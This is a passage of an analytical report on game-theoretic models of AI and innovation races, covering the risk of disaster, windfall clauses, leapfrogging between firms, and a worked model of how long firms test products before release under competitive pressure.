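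Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −*e* if it loses the race and 0 if it wins, where *e* measures enmity. If both states are at the second level and wait for mastery, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of −*e*/2. Suppose one state tries the weaker version now instead. The attempt has a probability *q* of ending the race, in victory or disaster, and a probability δ of causing a disaster. It changes that state's expected payoff by *qe*/2 − δ, so it is worth making if *eq* is greater than 2δ. For example, if one attempt in eight ends the race and one in a hundred causes a disaster, the states wait as long as enmity is no higher than 0.16.

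Above that threshold, tied states deploy early. A laggard one level behind may still hold back because it barely understands the only version it can build. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical cases, its attempt carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, compared with 1 percent for a tied state using the weaker version. In this middle range of enmity, the race becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up.

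If enmity is high and the laggard's crude version has a good enough chance of working, the laggard deploys it despite the risk. Waiting would probably mean losing, which the laggard considers almost as bad as a disaster. In this case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands. A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may rush to win before the laggard causes a disaster that harms both.

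These results hold for particular ranges of risk and speed of progress, and Stafford and colleagues look only at the equilibrium with the lowest risk. The laggard in their model behaves like the follower in the two-stage calculation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some laboratory support, with an exploratory finding that participants who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often.

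The model suggests that the risk comes before the very end of the race, because states are reckless before they master the technology and safe once they have. This timing may reflect how Stafford and colleagues define mastery more than how races work, since they get largely similar results if the third level is no safer than the others. They also suggest, without modeling it, that in a race that ends when the laggard gives up, corner-cutting would peak around when the contest stops being close.

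In this model, safety research can backfire by making states more willing to deploy. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back their most powerful versions while they are a level apart if deploying one carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If research lowers that risk below about 17 percent, they deploy at every opportunity, and the total risk goes up. Further improvements then reduce the total risk, because the states are already deploying whenever they can. Lowering enmity never increases the risk in this model, so it is a more dependable remedy than a partial improvement in safety.

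### Racing for something nobody wants built

In Armstrong's model, teams cannot stay out of the race, and the model assigns no payoff to a world where nobody builds AI. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask whether firms would still race if they preferred that world. The prize in their model is artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

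If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. In the model, a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive below a critical market size and negative above it, but firms race even when it is negative.

A firm can rationally compete even when it would rather nobody won, because staying out doesn't protect it from a rival's catastrophe, as Dziuda explains in an account of the research from UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school. Suppose that a firm gains 10 from winning safely and loses 20 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whichever firm wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the firm would prefer that nobody won. But if a rival wins, the firm expects −0.4 × 20 = −8. Winning leaves it 6 better off than losing to a rival,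 so it competes.

Making the catastrophe worse does not change this decision. If it causes a loss of 200 instead of 20, winning is worth −74 and losing is worth −80, still a difference of 6. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result for the timing of deployment. The catastrophe appears in every player's payoffs and cancels out, so its size does not deter them.

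The cancellation is complete only if a firm's own choices do not affect the probability of catastrophe. A firm that can reduce the danger by spending more on safety has a stronger reason to do so when the catastrophe would be worse. It may then race more carefully, but it could still prefer racing to dropping out.

Executives who warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the race may therefore be sincere. They could also want regulation for selfish reasons, since a common rule would spare them the pressure to match less careful rivals. The model shows only that the warnings and the spending are consistent, not that any particular executive thinks this way.

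Restricting firms' resources, such as computing power, always delays AGI in expectation, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on which side of the critical market size the industry is on. According to UChicago Harris, additional resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because those firms have room to work on safety as well as capability. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In the model, it also helps if firms credibly promise to go slowly and, in some circumstances, if there is a cautious public project.

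### Sharing the prize

If firms cut corners because they fear coming second, another remedy is to make second place less bad. Under a *windfall clause*, which researchers proposed in 2020, AI developers promise to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong's model. The winner gives away a share τ of its profits. A second number, *d*, measures how bad firms consider the donations, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

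The clause has the same effect on safety as reducing enmity from *e* to *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*). For two teams at full enmity with public capabilities and μ = 2, the risk of disaster without a clause is 42 percent. If *d* is 0.2, pledging half the profits lowers the risk to 25 percent, and pledging nine tenths lowers it to 6 percent. Pledging all the profits eliminates the risk, because no team gains anything by beating another.

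The clause improves safety only to the extent that losers value what the winner gives away. Shrinking the prize would not by itself change how reckless firms are, because destroying half of it halves both what a firm gains by winning and what it would lose in a disaster. So if firms regard donated money as wasted, *d* is 1, the formula leaves enmity at *e*, and firms are as reckless as before.

This depends on the company having nothing else at stake. Suppose it also has a business worth *B*, which it keeps if it loses the race but not if there is a disaster. With a prize of *W*, its effective enmity is *W*/(*W* + *B*). This is 0.5 if the prize is worth as much as the business, and 0.9 if it is worth nine times as much. For this company, a bigger prize does mean less safety, and a clause that merely wasted part of the winnings would make the race a little safer.

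Firms may well want to sign such a clause. In the full-enmity example, each team expects a payoff of 0.29 without a clause, since it wins half the time and 58 percent of wins are safe. If both pledge everything, each expects 1 − *d*, so both gain as long as *d* is below 0.71. With enmity at 0.5, the limit falls to about 0.4, because the original race is less dangerous and fixing it gains them less.

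A pledge can also benefit a leader after everyone's capabilities are known. If its lead allows it a safety of only 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, a pledge of 56 percent lets it take complete precautions without the second team trying to overtake. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89, because the much greater chance of receiving the profits outweighs the share it gives up.

Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to commit first. Enforcement is harder because, as they acknowledge, a company with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. Rivals who expect it to break its promise have no reason to slow down. The model also assumes the winner can divide the prize and give it away. That is reasonable for profits, but a donation would do little to reassure a government that fears a rival's military advantage.

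## How do firms compete when every lead is temporary?

In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter described capitalism as an evolutionary process in which new goods, production methods and markets keep displacing old ones. He called this *creative destruction*. *Innovation and Industry Evolution* (Reinganum, 1985) models it as a sequence of races to innovate. In each race, one firm holds the current patent and the others challenge it. The winner earns monopoly profits only until some firm wins the next race.

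The incumbent in this race spends less on research than its challengers because it has less to gain, as Rasmusen (1989) explains in *A Theory of Rivalry*. Suppose the current product earns 5 a year and its successor would earn 6. A challenger that finds the successor gains 6, but the incumbent gains only 1 because it loses the income from its old product. Economists call this the *replacement effect*.

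In *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt explained the growth of a whole economy as the result of such races. They shared half of the 2025 economics prize for the theory (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025). In their model, the replacement effect is so strong that incumbents do no research and outsiders make every innovation.

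### What a temporary lead is worth

Suppose that a leading firm earns a rent of π a year, discounts future money at a rate *r*, and loses its lead at a hazard rate of λ a year. If *V* is the value of the lead, the yearly return on it, *rV*, must equal the rent minus the expected loss from being overtaken:

*rV* = π − λ*V*, so *V* = π/(*r* + λ).

At a discount rate of 10 percent, a permanent lead that earns $5 billion a year is worth $50 billion. If rivals replace the leader twice a year on average, λ is 2 and the lead is worth 5/2.1, or about $2.4 billion. The discount rate hardly affects the value of such a short lead. Halving it to 5 percent would add less than $0.1 billion, whereas it would double the value of the permanent lead to $100 billion. The formula gives the same value if the leader's rent erodes smoothly at the rate λ instead of ending suddenly when a rival overtakes it.

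The assumption that a firm leaves with nothing when it loses the lead fits an outsider that gets one chance, but not two firms that keep overtaking each other, because the loser of one round is the challenger in the next. Ignoring research costs, let *L* be the value of leading and *F* the value of following. If each firm overtakes the other at the rate λ, then *rL* = π − λ(*L* − *F*) and *rF* = λ(*L* − *F*). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *L* − *F* = π/(*r* + 2λ).

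With the same numbers, the difference is about $1.2 billion, or three months' rent. The follower's value, *F*, is $24.4 billion, because the follower will lead about half the time. So the firms are competing for about a twentieth of what each is already worth. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) make the same point more generally in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*. A firm's incentive to innovate depends on the difference between what it would earn in rents if it succeeded and if it failed, so a successful firm's profits may be a poor guide to that incentive.

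### Does the lead change hands?

The formula takes λ as given, but λ depends on who does the research. If the incumbent wins every round, its lead is permanent, no matter how many rounds there are.

One reason to expect this is that a monopolist can lose more from a challenger's entry than the challenger gains, which works against the replacement effect. Suppose that a monopolist earns 10 a year and that each firm would earn 3 if a challenger patented a competing technology. The challenger would gain 3 from the patent, while the monopolist would avoid losing 7 by getting it first. As Giovannetti (2001) recounts in *Perpetual Leapfrogging in Bertrand Duopoly*, Gilbert and Newbery proved in 1982 that a monopolist in this position wins the patent. Reinganum replied a year later that the challenger is more likely to win if the new product is good enough. If the product would make either firm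 a monopolist, the incumbent has no shared market to prevent, and only the replacement effect remains. In 1986, Vickers studied firms bidding for each of a series of smaller improvements and found that the same firm stays ahead under price competition.

Giovannetti gets the opposite result by changing how firms obtain the technology. In his model, either firm can adopt the latest cost-saving technology, such as a new generation of computer processors, by paying a fixed cost instead of bidding for exclusive rights. The firm with the lower unit cost then takes the whole market at a price equal to its rival's unit cost. If the follower adopts, it charges the old leader's low cost and sells a lot. If the leader adopts again, it still charges the follower's high cost, so it sells less and the savings apply to fewer units. The follower therefore gains more from each new technology, and the firms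 can take turns leading.

Whether firms keep overtaking each other forever depends on demand. Suppose that each generation cuts costs by a fifth and that customers spend $10 billion per period whatever the price. Each new leader then earns $2 billion. If demand responds less strongly to price, so that halving the price raises sales by only about 40 percent, each leader earns about 11 percent less than the one before. Eventually these earnings no longer cover the cost of adopting the next generation, and the overtaking stops.

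*The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments* (Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning, 2015) also finds that leapfrogging is the typical outcome, in a model where technological progress is uncertain. Prices stay flat for a time, then drop permanently when one firm overtakes the other. Temporary leads therefore seem most plausible where the next product is a large improvement or where the laggard can buy what it needs to produce more cheaply.

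### Jumping ahead or catching up first

In Reinganum's race, any challenger can jump straight to the front. But Aghion and colleagues think most innovation happens in industries where a few established firms already earn rents. In their *step-by-step* model, a laggard must catch up with the leader before it can move ahead. *Catching-up or Leapfrogging* covers an intermediate case, in which a successful laggard may either draw level or jump ahead.

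An example shows how much this rule matters, and how much it matters that a lead can be undone. *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2019) describes two firms that each earn 0.5 a year when level. When one is ahead, it earns 1 and the other earns nothing. A firm that advances at a hazard rate of *p* a year pays *p*²/2 a year. Solving this contest with a discount rate of 10 percent under three rules gives the following hazard rates.

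| Position | Follower jumps ahead | Follower must draw level first | Same, but a two-step lead is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level (each) | does not recur | 0.90 | 3.79 |
| Leader | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Follower | 0.78 | 0.68 | 1.96 |

The first column shows creative destruction between two firms. The leader makes no effort, because in this example a longer lead earns it nothing extra. The follower works at a constant rate until it succeeds, and then the two swap places. Total effort never changes, so this version exactly fits the idea of a steady race.

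In the second column, the same profits produce uneven effort. The firms' combined hazard rate is 1.81 when they are level, falls to 0.68 when one of them leads, and rises again every time the follower catches up.

The third column is Liu and colleagues' own version. It has a finish line, because a firm that gets two steps ahead earns 1 a year for ever, so it belongs with the races for a single prize. The leader's yearly profit is no higher two steps ahead than one step ahead, but the prospect of keeping it permanently is enough to raise effort from 0.90 to 3.79 when the firms are level. The leader works almost twice as hard as the follower, partly because the leader wants to avoid another expensive contest on level terms, and the follower knows that catching up would start one.

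However, the contest in the third column lasts less than six months on average and produces about three successful steps, after which nobody does any research. The step-by-step race without a permanent prize takes about three years to produce as many, but it continues afterwards. A race for one prize can therefore be far more intense while it lasts and still involve less total effort.

Patience also affects the two races differently. If the discount rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, the effort of firms that are level doubles to 7.6 in the race with a permanent lead, but rises only from 0.90 to 0.95 in the race without one. Liu and colleagues prove that as the interest rate falls towards zero, the difference between the leader's effort and the follower's grows without limit.

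### Escaping a close rival

Level firms have a motive to innovate that a monopolist lacks, because taking the lead lets them escape competition with each other. The motive grows stronger as price competition gets fiercer. In the step-by-step example, level firms earn 0.5 each, as they might if they divided the market peacefully. If they undercut each other's prices instead, they earn less, so they gain more by taking the lead.

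| Profit of each firm when level | Effort when level (each) | Follower's effort | Share of time level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.58 | 21% |
| 0 | 1.32 | 0.52 | 16% |

Fiercer competition makes firms work harder when they are level, but when one is behind, it works less hard because catching up now brings it less profit. Fiercer competition also makes effort more uneven over time. In the last row, the combined hazard rate is 2.64 when the firms are level, about five times the rate of 0.52 when they are not. The firms are level only a sixth of the time, but half of all successful steps happen then, because each step that breaks a tie is followed by one that restores it.

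In this example, average effort falls from 0.99 to 0.87 as competition gets fiercer, because the firms spend less time level with each other. This result depends on the assumption that a leader can't extend its lead. Aghion and colleagues also solve their model for gaps of any size, with innovations small enough to match American growth and research spending (each cuts the labour needed per unit by about 12 percent). In that version, leaders keep innovating, though less than level firms do, and more competition nearly always speeds up growth.

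Imitation can speed up progress even though it weakens the incentive to get ahead. Suppose the firms earn nothing when level and followers can also catch up for free at some rate, perhaps because patents are weak. If the rate is 0.5 a year, each level firm's effort falls from 1.32 to 0.94, because any lead will be shorter. But the firms are level more often, 29 percent of the time, and the best available technology advances every 22 months instead of every 28. If the rate is 10 a year, a lead is hardly worth having and the technology advances only about once in five years. In most of the cases Aghion and colleagues study, a little imitation likewise speeds up progress, while a lot of it stops progress.

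Helping a laggard copy the leader can make a race faster or slower. The formula for the value of a lead captures only how copying discourages effort, because it leaves out how often the firms are level.

### When a distant follower gives up

In Aghion and colleagues' main model, a follower may work harder as the gap grows, because one success brings it level with the leader from any distance. A firm that is three steps behind therefore recovers three steps at once. When each innovation is very small and the firms' products are not perfect substitutes, that firm works about three times as hard as a firm that is one step behind.

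In a variation on their main model, Aghion and colleagues make catching up harder the further behind a firm is, which they say may be more realistic. Followers do less research than in the main model. Leaders and level firms do more, because each step they gain also makes it harder for the rival to catch up. Being far behind may therefore discourage a firm that has to repeat the leader's work, but it shouldn't discourage one that can buy or copy the missing technology all at once.

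A race without a finish line can still end if falling behind discourages the follower enough. In Andrews (2016), *Two Ways to the Top*, a follower can overtake with a single success, but its research costs more the further behind it is, and beyond some gap it stops doing research. The leader also does less research as it pulls ahead, because each further step adds less to its profits. If the follower stops before the leader does, or at the same gap, the lead can grow until neither firm does any more research, which makes the lead permanent.

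Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004) studies two firms that innovate repeatedly and finds that competition is not generally fiercest when they are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to discourage its rival and secure a durable lead. It also invests when it is behind, both to regain the lead and to keep the rival from getting away. As Andrews reads the result, a firm with a moderate lead has no urgent need to defend it and is too far from discouraging its rival for extra effort to be worthwhile.

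In Hörner's race, a burst of effort can come when the gap between the firms is wide. For the leader, this is rather like a final sprint, except that the finish is a gap of a certain size, which the firms may approach early, late or never. Andrews finds the more familiar pattern, in which firms work hardest when the gap is small, by assuming that followers can leapfrog the leader and that their costs are higher the further behind they are. Both patterns require assumptions beyond temporary rents.

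### Races that end and races that don't

Rasmusen's paper, once titled *Races for Relative Position, Ending and Endless*, compares the last period of a contest with earlier ones. Two players divide a fixed benefit each period, with the larger share going to whoever is ahead, and they may also receive a final payment based on their ranking at the end. They work hardest when they are tied, because each can then either take the lead or fall behind. When one is ahead in the last period, both make the same effort, because the follower would gain whatever the leader would lose.

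In the second-to-last period, the leader works harder than the follower. If the follower draws level, both will have to fight hard in the last period, which gives the leader more reason to succeed now and the follower less. Rasmusen extends this result to longer contests, but he abandoned the draft and notes in it that the proof of a crucial step is flawed, so the argument is sound only for the last two periods.

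His set-up also shows how an end date affects a race for temporary profits. Effort in each period affects who is ahead in the next, so a lead won in the last period has no time to earn anything. Without a closing payment, both players stop working in that period. In Reinganum's earlier race for a single discovery, a known closing date made firms speed up, because the whole prize was still available on the last day. A race for temporary profits needs a prize at the end to produce a similar final sprint.

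Endless races are harder to predict. Rasmusen argues that if players care enough about the future, threats can sustain many patterns of effort. For example, each player might hold back as long as the other does, and punish any burst of effort by the other with a long burst of its own. His main results are still one possible equilibrium among many.

### Gambling without a finish line

A follower in a continuing race can also change its method. Andrews gives the example of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. In the mid-1980s most specialists expected organic compounds to set the next temperature record. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, tried a family of metal oxides called perovskites and beat the record by a wide margin. Neither was an expert in organic compounds, which were getting harder to master as that field advanced, so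 trying perovskites took them less effort than catching up, even though perovskites looked unpromising.

In his model, a firm chooses between a standard method and a "crazy" one, which is less likely to succeed for the same effort. The standard method costs a follower more the further it falls behind, but the cost of the crazy method doesn't depend on the gap. Once the gap reaches a certain size, the follower switches to the crazy method and keeps using it until it overtakes the leader. Its effort stays constant during that time, so the leader can't discourage it by pulling further ahead, and the stalemate in which both firms stop need not arise.

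The option also affects firms that are not using it. If the crazy method becomes cheaper, falling far behind does less harm and a long lead is less secure, so both firms in Andrews's simulations work less hard while the gap is small. If the change in cost is small, they also spend less total time using the crazy method, because the gap grows more slowly and a distant follower gets close again sooner.

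Besides cost, a firm's position in the race can give it a reason to gamble. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe*, let two firms choose how much their relative position varies without changing its average movement. Patient firms take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead, because profit has a floor and a ceiling. For example, if a firm six months behind already earns nothing, a gamble with even odds of gaining or losing three months can only help it. The same gamble can only hurt a firm six months ahead if that firm already earns the maximum.

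The follower in Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* gambles for a similar reason, but only until it quits or somebody wins. In a continuing race, a firm can gamble again each time it falls far behind. Gambling does not necessarily narrow the gap between firms. In Cabral's race between research paths, the laggard picks a less promising path just to be different from the leader, and the leader's advantage grows on average.

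### Effort follows the gap and not the date

Most of these models are stationary, so effort depends on the gap and its long-run average is constant. Effort can still swing widely whenever the gap changes, as it does by a factor of five in the step-by-step example, and these swings keep recurring. Effort is steady from month to month only in the leapfrogging version of that example.

Stationarity is partly an assumption, because Aghion and colleagues consider only equilibria in which a firm's effort depends on how far ahead or behind it is. That rules out the threats Rasmusen describes, under which a firm's effort could depend on what its rival did last year. Stationarity also requires the conditions of the race to stay the same. In Giovannetti's industry with weak demand, each lead is worth less than the last, and firms eventually behave differently even when the gap between them is unchanged.

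Like the classic patent-race models, these models leave out safety, but they show what a firm could lose. In the $5 billion example, a follower that destroyed its own business in an accident would lose about twenty times what it could gain by taking the lead. How careful this potential loss makes the firm depends on how likely the accident is and whether the firm would bear the loss itself.

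## How long would a firm test a product whose profits are shrinking?

A firm that tests a product before releasing it gives up some profit now to make an accident less likely later. The small model below, created for this report with invented numbers, illustrates how long such a firm would test.

Suppose that a firm has finished a product and tests it for *d* weeks before release.

- An untested product has a probability *h*₀ of a serious failure. Testing removes faults at a rate *k*, so after *d* weeks the probability is *h*₀e^(−*kd*).
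- A failure costs the firm *D*.
- The product would earn π₀ a week if the firm released it immediately. This flow of profit shrinks at a rate δ as rivals advance, whether or not the firm has released anything.

A firm that releases after *d* weeks earns π₀e^(−δ*d*)/δ in total and expects to lose *h*₀*D*e^(−*kd*) to failures. A little more testing costs it π₀e^(−δ*d*) per week in profit and saves it *kh*₀*D*e^(−*kd*) per week in expected losses. It stops when the two are equal, which gives

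*d** = ln(*kh*₀*D*/π₀)/(*k* − δ).

If *kh*₀*D* is no more than π₀, the firm does not test at all. The formula applies only when *k* is larger than δ, meaning that the risk shrinks faster than profits do. If profits shrink faster, the firm either releases the product at once or never releases it.

For example, let *k* be 0.5, so each week of testing removes 39 percent of the remaining risk. Let *h*₀ be 10 percent, *D* $10 billion and π₀ $50 million. Suppose profits stay flat until a successor replaces the product on a fixed date, so δ is zero and each week of delay costs $50 million.

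| Week of testing | Risk falls to | Expected loss avoided | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.1% | $393 million | $50 million |
| Second | 3.7% | $239 million | $50 million |
| Third | 2.2% | $145 million | $50 million |
| Fourth | 1.4% | $88 million | $50 million |
| Fifth | 0.8% | $53 million | $50 million |
| Sixth | 0.5% | $32 million | $50 million |

The fifth week of testing barely pays for itself as a whole, but its last few days do not, so the firm stops after 4.6 weeks, with a remaining risk of 1 percent. When profits are flat, the remaining risk equals π₀/(*kD*), regardless of the initial risk. If the initial risk were 20 percent, the firm would test for 6 weeks and again stop at 1 percent.

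Software engineers have used a rule like this for decades. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) sets out a version by Goel and Okumoto. It balances the cost of another week of testing against the extra cost of fixing faults after release, and has the same form as the formula above when δ is zero. It also gives a testing time of zero if delay is expensive enough. The formula above adds rivals, whose progress makes the product worth less each week.

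### The same product in a race for one prize

Now suppose that the first firm to release the product wins a prize of $1 trillion. A week of delay costs a firm, on average, $1 trillion times the chance that a rival releases the product that week.

| Chance that a rival finishes in a given week | Cost of a week's delay | Testing time | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $10 million | 7.8 weeks | 0.2% |
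| 0.01% | $100 million | 3.2 weeks | 2% |
| 0.02% | $200 million | 1.8 weeks | 4% |
| 0.05% or more | $500 million or more | none | 10% |

These results match the claim being examined. A firm that earns the same temporary profits from every release tests each one for 4.6 weeks. A firm racing for the single prize tests for a long time while its rival is far from finishing, then less and less as the rival gets closer. It stops testing when the rival's chance of finishing reaches 0.05 percent a week, or only about 2.6 percent a year.

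However, both firms follow the same rule, and only the cost of a week's delay differs. A firm whose temporary profits reached $500 million a week, or $26 billion a year, would also skip testing. Much of the contrast therefore comes from the assumed prize of $1 trillion and profits of $50 million a week. The structure of the race affects how the cost of delay changes over time, since a rival's chance of finishing can rise sharply as the end approaches.

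The example also assumes that a firm whose product fails keeps the prize and pays only $10 billion. If a failure destroyed the prize as well, the firm would be far more careful. It would test for 12.5 weeks if the rival's weekly chance were 0.01 percent, 9.2 weeks at 0.05 percent, and more than 3 weeks even at 1 percent. It would release an untested product only if that chance were above 5 or 6 percent a week. As in Armstrong's model, the size of the prize then makes almost no difference. A firm is therefore most reckless when it expects to keep its winnings after an accident that mainly hurts other people.

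### Many small risks and one large one

With a 1 percent risk per release, the chance of at least one failure over twenty releases is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single untested release. Starting with its eleventh release, the firm with temporary profits is more likely to have had a failure than the firm that makes one untested release.

Twenty releases need not take long. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report on a new model, on September 3, 2026. By November 17 it had published four more reports: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* and the *GPT-6.2 System Card*. At that pace, twenty such reports would take about a year. The releases would not all carry equal risk, though, because some of the reports cover updates or specialised models.

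The 18 percent figure assumes that releases fail independently, but successive versions of one product may share flaws. If all twenty releases shared the same hidden flaw and nothing else could go wrong, the total risk would be 1 percent. If instead about half of each release's risk came from a flaw common to all of them and half from its own faults, the total would be about 10 percent, the same as for the single untested release.

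Frequent releases can also teach developers how danger rises with capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) warns that evaluators will know less about this if competition leaves them with only a few jumps in capability to observe. A firm that releases in small steps may therefore get better at testing as it goes, with more experience to draw on than a firm that saves everything for one large step.

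Failures may also differ in severity. If each failure does $10 billion of damage, the twenty releases have an expected cost of $2 billion and the single untested release $1 billion. If a failure of the prize-winning product did more than twice as much damage as a failure of one of the twenty, the single release would have the higher expected cost. If it did $1 trillion of damage, its expected cost would be $100 billion, fifty times that of the twenty releases. A product important enough to decide a contest seems likely to do more damage if it fails, so counting failures probably makes the race for one prize look safer than it is.

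### Does faster decay shorten testing?

It might seem obvious that firms test less when profits shrink faster. In the model, the effect depends on what else changes.

| Profits shrink each week by about | Testing if opening profit is $50 million a week | Testing if lifetime earnings are $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 4.8 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
| 5% | 5.1 weeks | 5.1 weeks |
| 10% | 5.8 weeks | 4.0 weeks |
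| 20% | 7.7 weeks | 3.1 weeks |

A product's lifetime earnings are what it would bring in if the firm released it immediately. If that total is fixed and profits shrink faster, more of the earnings come in the opening weeks, so the firm loses more by missing each of those weeks. This might describe a video game that sells mostly to the same group of enthusiasts, who all buy it sooner or later.

If the opening profit is fixed instead, a firm tests for longer when its profits shrink faster. After a month of tests, less profit remains, so waiting another week costs the firm less. In this version, a firm that expects to be overtaken soon is therefore more careful.

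At realistic rates, the speed of decay may not matter much. PitchBook's low estimate for the half-life of a lead on AI benchmarks is six months, or a decay of about 2.7 percent a week. With the opening profit fixed at $50 million, decay at that rate lengthens testing only from 4.6 to 4.9 weeks. Doubling the profit would have a much larger effect, shortening testing by 1.5 weeks.

### When does the clock start?

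The model assumes that profits shrink from the day the product is finished. This makes sense if rivals are developing their own versions and will finish them at the same time whatever the firm does. But if rivals advance by copying the firm's product, they can't start until it is released. A week of testing then delays the profits without reducing them, and the firm loses only a week's interest on them.

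With a discount rate of 10 percent a year and lifetime earnings of $1 billion, the interest comes to about $2 million a week. The firm would test for 11 weeks and reduce the risk to 0.04 percent.

A firm without rivals would also test for 11 weeks if its product had the same earnings, so 11 weeks is a baseline for measuring corner-cutting. If rivals are advancing independently and profits shrink by 5 percent a week, the firm tests for 5.1 weeks and leaves a 0.8 percent risk of failure. Competition therefore shortens testing by about six weeks and makes a failure about twenty times as likely.

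An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so racing ahead often speeds competitors up. To the extent this is true, early release does less to protect a firm's profits than its managers might think. In practice, rivals probably copy some features and develop others themselves, so a week's delay would cost between $2 million and $50 million.

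*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* suggests that developers who can guess when their rivals will release may treat that date as a soft deadline. Suppose a rival will release in three weeks, and the firm in the flat-profit example will lose some extra customers if it releases later than that. Stopping its tests at three weeks instead of 4.6 leaves the firm about $43 million worse off, counting both profits and the expected cost of failures. If losing the extra customers would cost more than that, the firm releases at three weeks and accepts a risk of 2.2 percent instead of 1 percent.

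So less than one week's profit is enough to double the risk. The firm's gains and losses nearly balance around the best stopping point, so stopping a little early costs the firm little, even though it raises the risk to anyone a failure would hurt. If rivals' release dates matter in this way, firms will cut corners mostly around expected launches, even though no launch decides the contest.

### What if profits grow?

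Corner-cutting stays steady only if the race is stationary, and a race in a fast-growing industry may not be. If profits are flat within each release but the opening profit π₀ triples each year while *D* stays at $10 billion, testing time falls by ln(3)/0.5, or 2.2 weeks, each year.

| Year | Opening profit per week | Testing time | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | 4.6 weeks | 1% |
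| 2 | $150 million | 2.4 weeks | 3% |
| 3 | $450 million | 0.2 weeks | 9% |
| 4 | $1.35 billion | none | 10% |

By the fourth year, this firm releases untested products, as a firm close to winning the single prize does. It does so because a week in the lead has become too valuable to give up for testing, even though nobody in its market is near a finish and leads last no longer than before.

The result depends on *D*, the cost of a failure to the firm. If *D* is mostly a fixed legal penalty, it stays the same as profits grow, and testing declines as in the table. If *D* is mostly lost customers and future business, it tends to grow with profits. When both triple, testing stays at 4.6 weeks. Even then, the public may be in more danger each year, because more people use the product and each failure may do more harm.

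Reports about OpenAI show how much testing time can change in practice. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays a Financial Times account that evaluators had six months to test GPT-4 in 2023 but later had days, sometimes less than a week, to test new models. The account relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

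With *k* at 0.5, growth in profits could not plausibly explain a drop in testing from 26 weeks to one, because the cost of a week's delay would have to rise about 270,000-fold. If *k* were 0.1, meaning a week of testing removed only about 10 percent of the remaining risk, a twelvefold rise would be enough. Either testing reduces risk slowly, or something other than profit also changed, such as the speed of the tests or the company's view of the danger.

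### Longer tests are not always safer

The speed of testing has a surprising effect on how long the firm tests. The table uses flat profits and keeps all the other numbers the same.

| Share of remaining risk that a week of testing removes | Testing time | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (*k* = 1) | 3.0 weeks | 0.5% |
| 39% (*k* = 0.5) | 4.6 weeks | 1% |
| 18% (*k* = 0.2) | 6.9 weeks | 2.5% |
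| 10% (*k* = 0.1) | 6.9 weeks | 5% |
| 5% (*k* = 0.05) | none | 10% |

Firms test longest when testing reduces risk fairly slowly. If it reduces risk quickly, they finish early because little risk remains, and if it does so very slowly, they don't test at all. Bostrom (2026) finds a similar pattern for society as a whole in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour launching superintelligent AI earlier, while intermediate progress justifies the longest delays.

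A company that automates its evaluations and cuts them from seven weeks to three could therefore be either releasing a product that is ten times safer or skipping most of the evaluation work.

The model also treats a product as harmless while the firm tests it. That may be wrong for AI systems, which companies can use internally before release. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) counts a month's pause in development as worthwhile only if the safety knowledge it adds prevents more danger later than existing systems create during that month. Each additional month of pause helps less. If safety knowledge reduces danger by about 8 percent a month, roughly the rate that Gan assumes, a 12-month pause saves only 7.5 times as much as its first month.

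### If every firm waits

The firm loses most of this money because its rivals don't wait while it tests. If every firm delayed its release by a week, all their profits would start a week later, and the firm would again lose only interest. Its cost of testing would fall from $50 million a week to about $2 million, and it would choose to test for 11 weeks.

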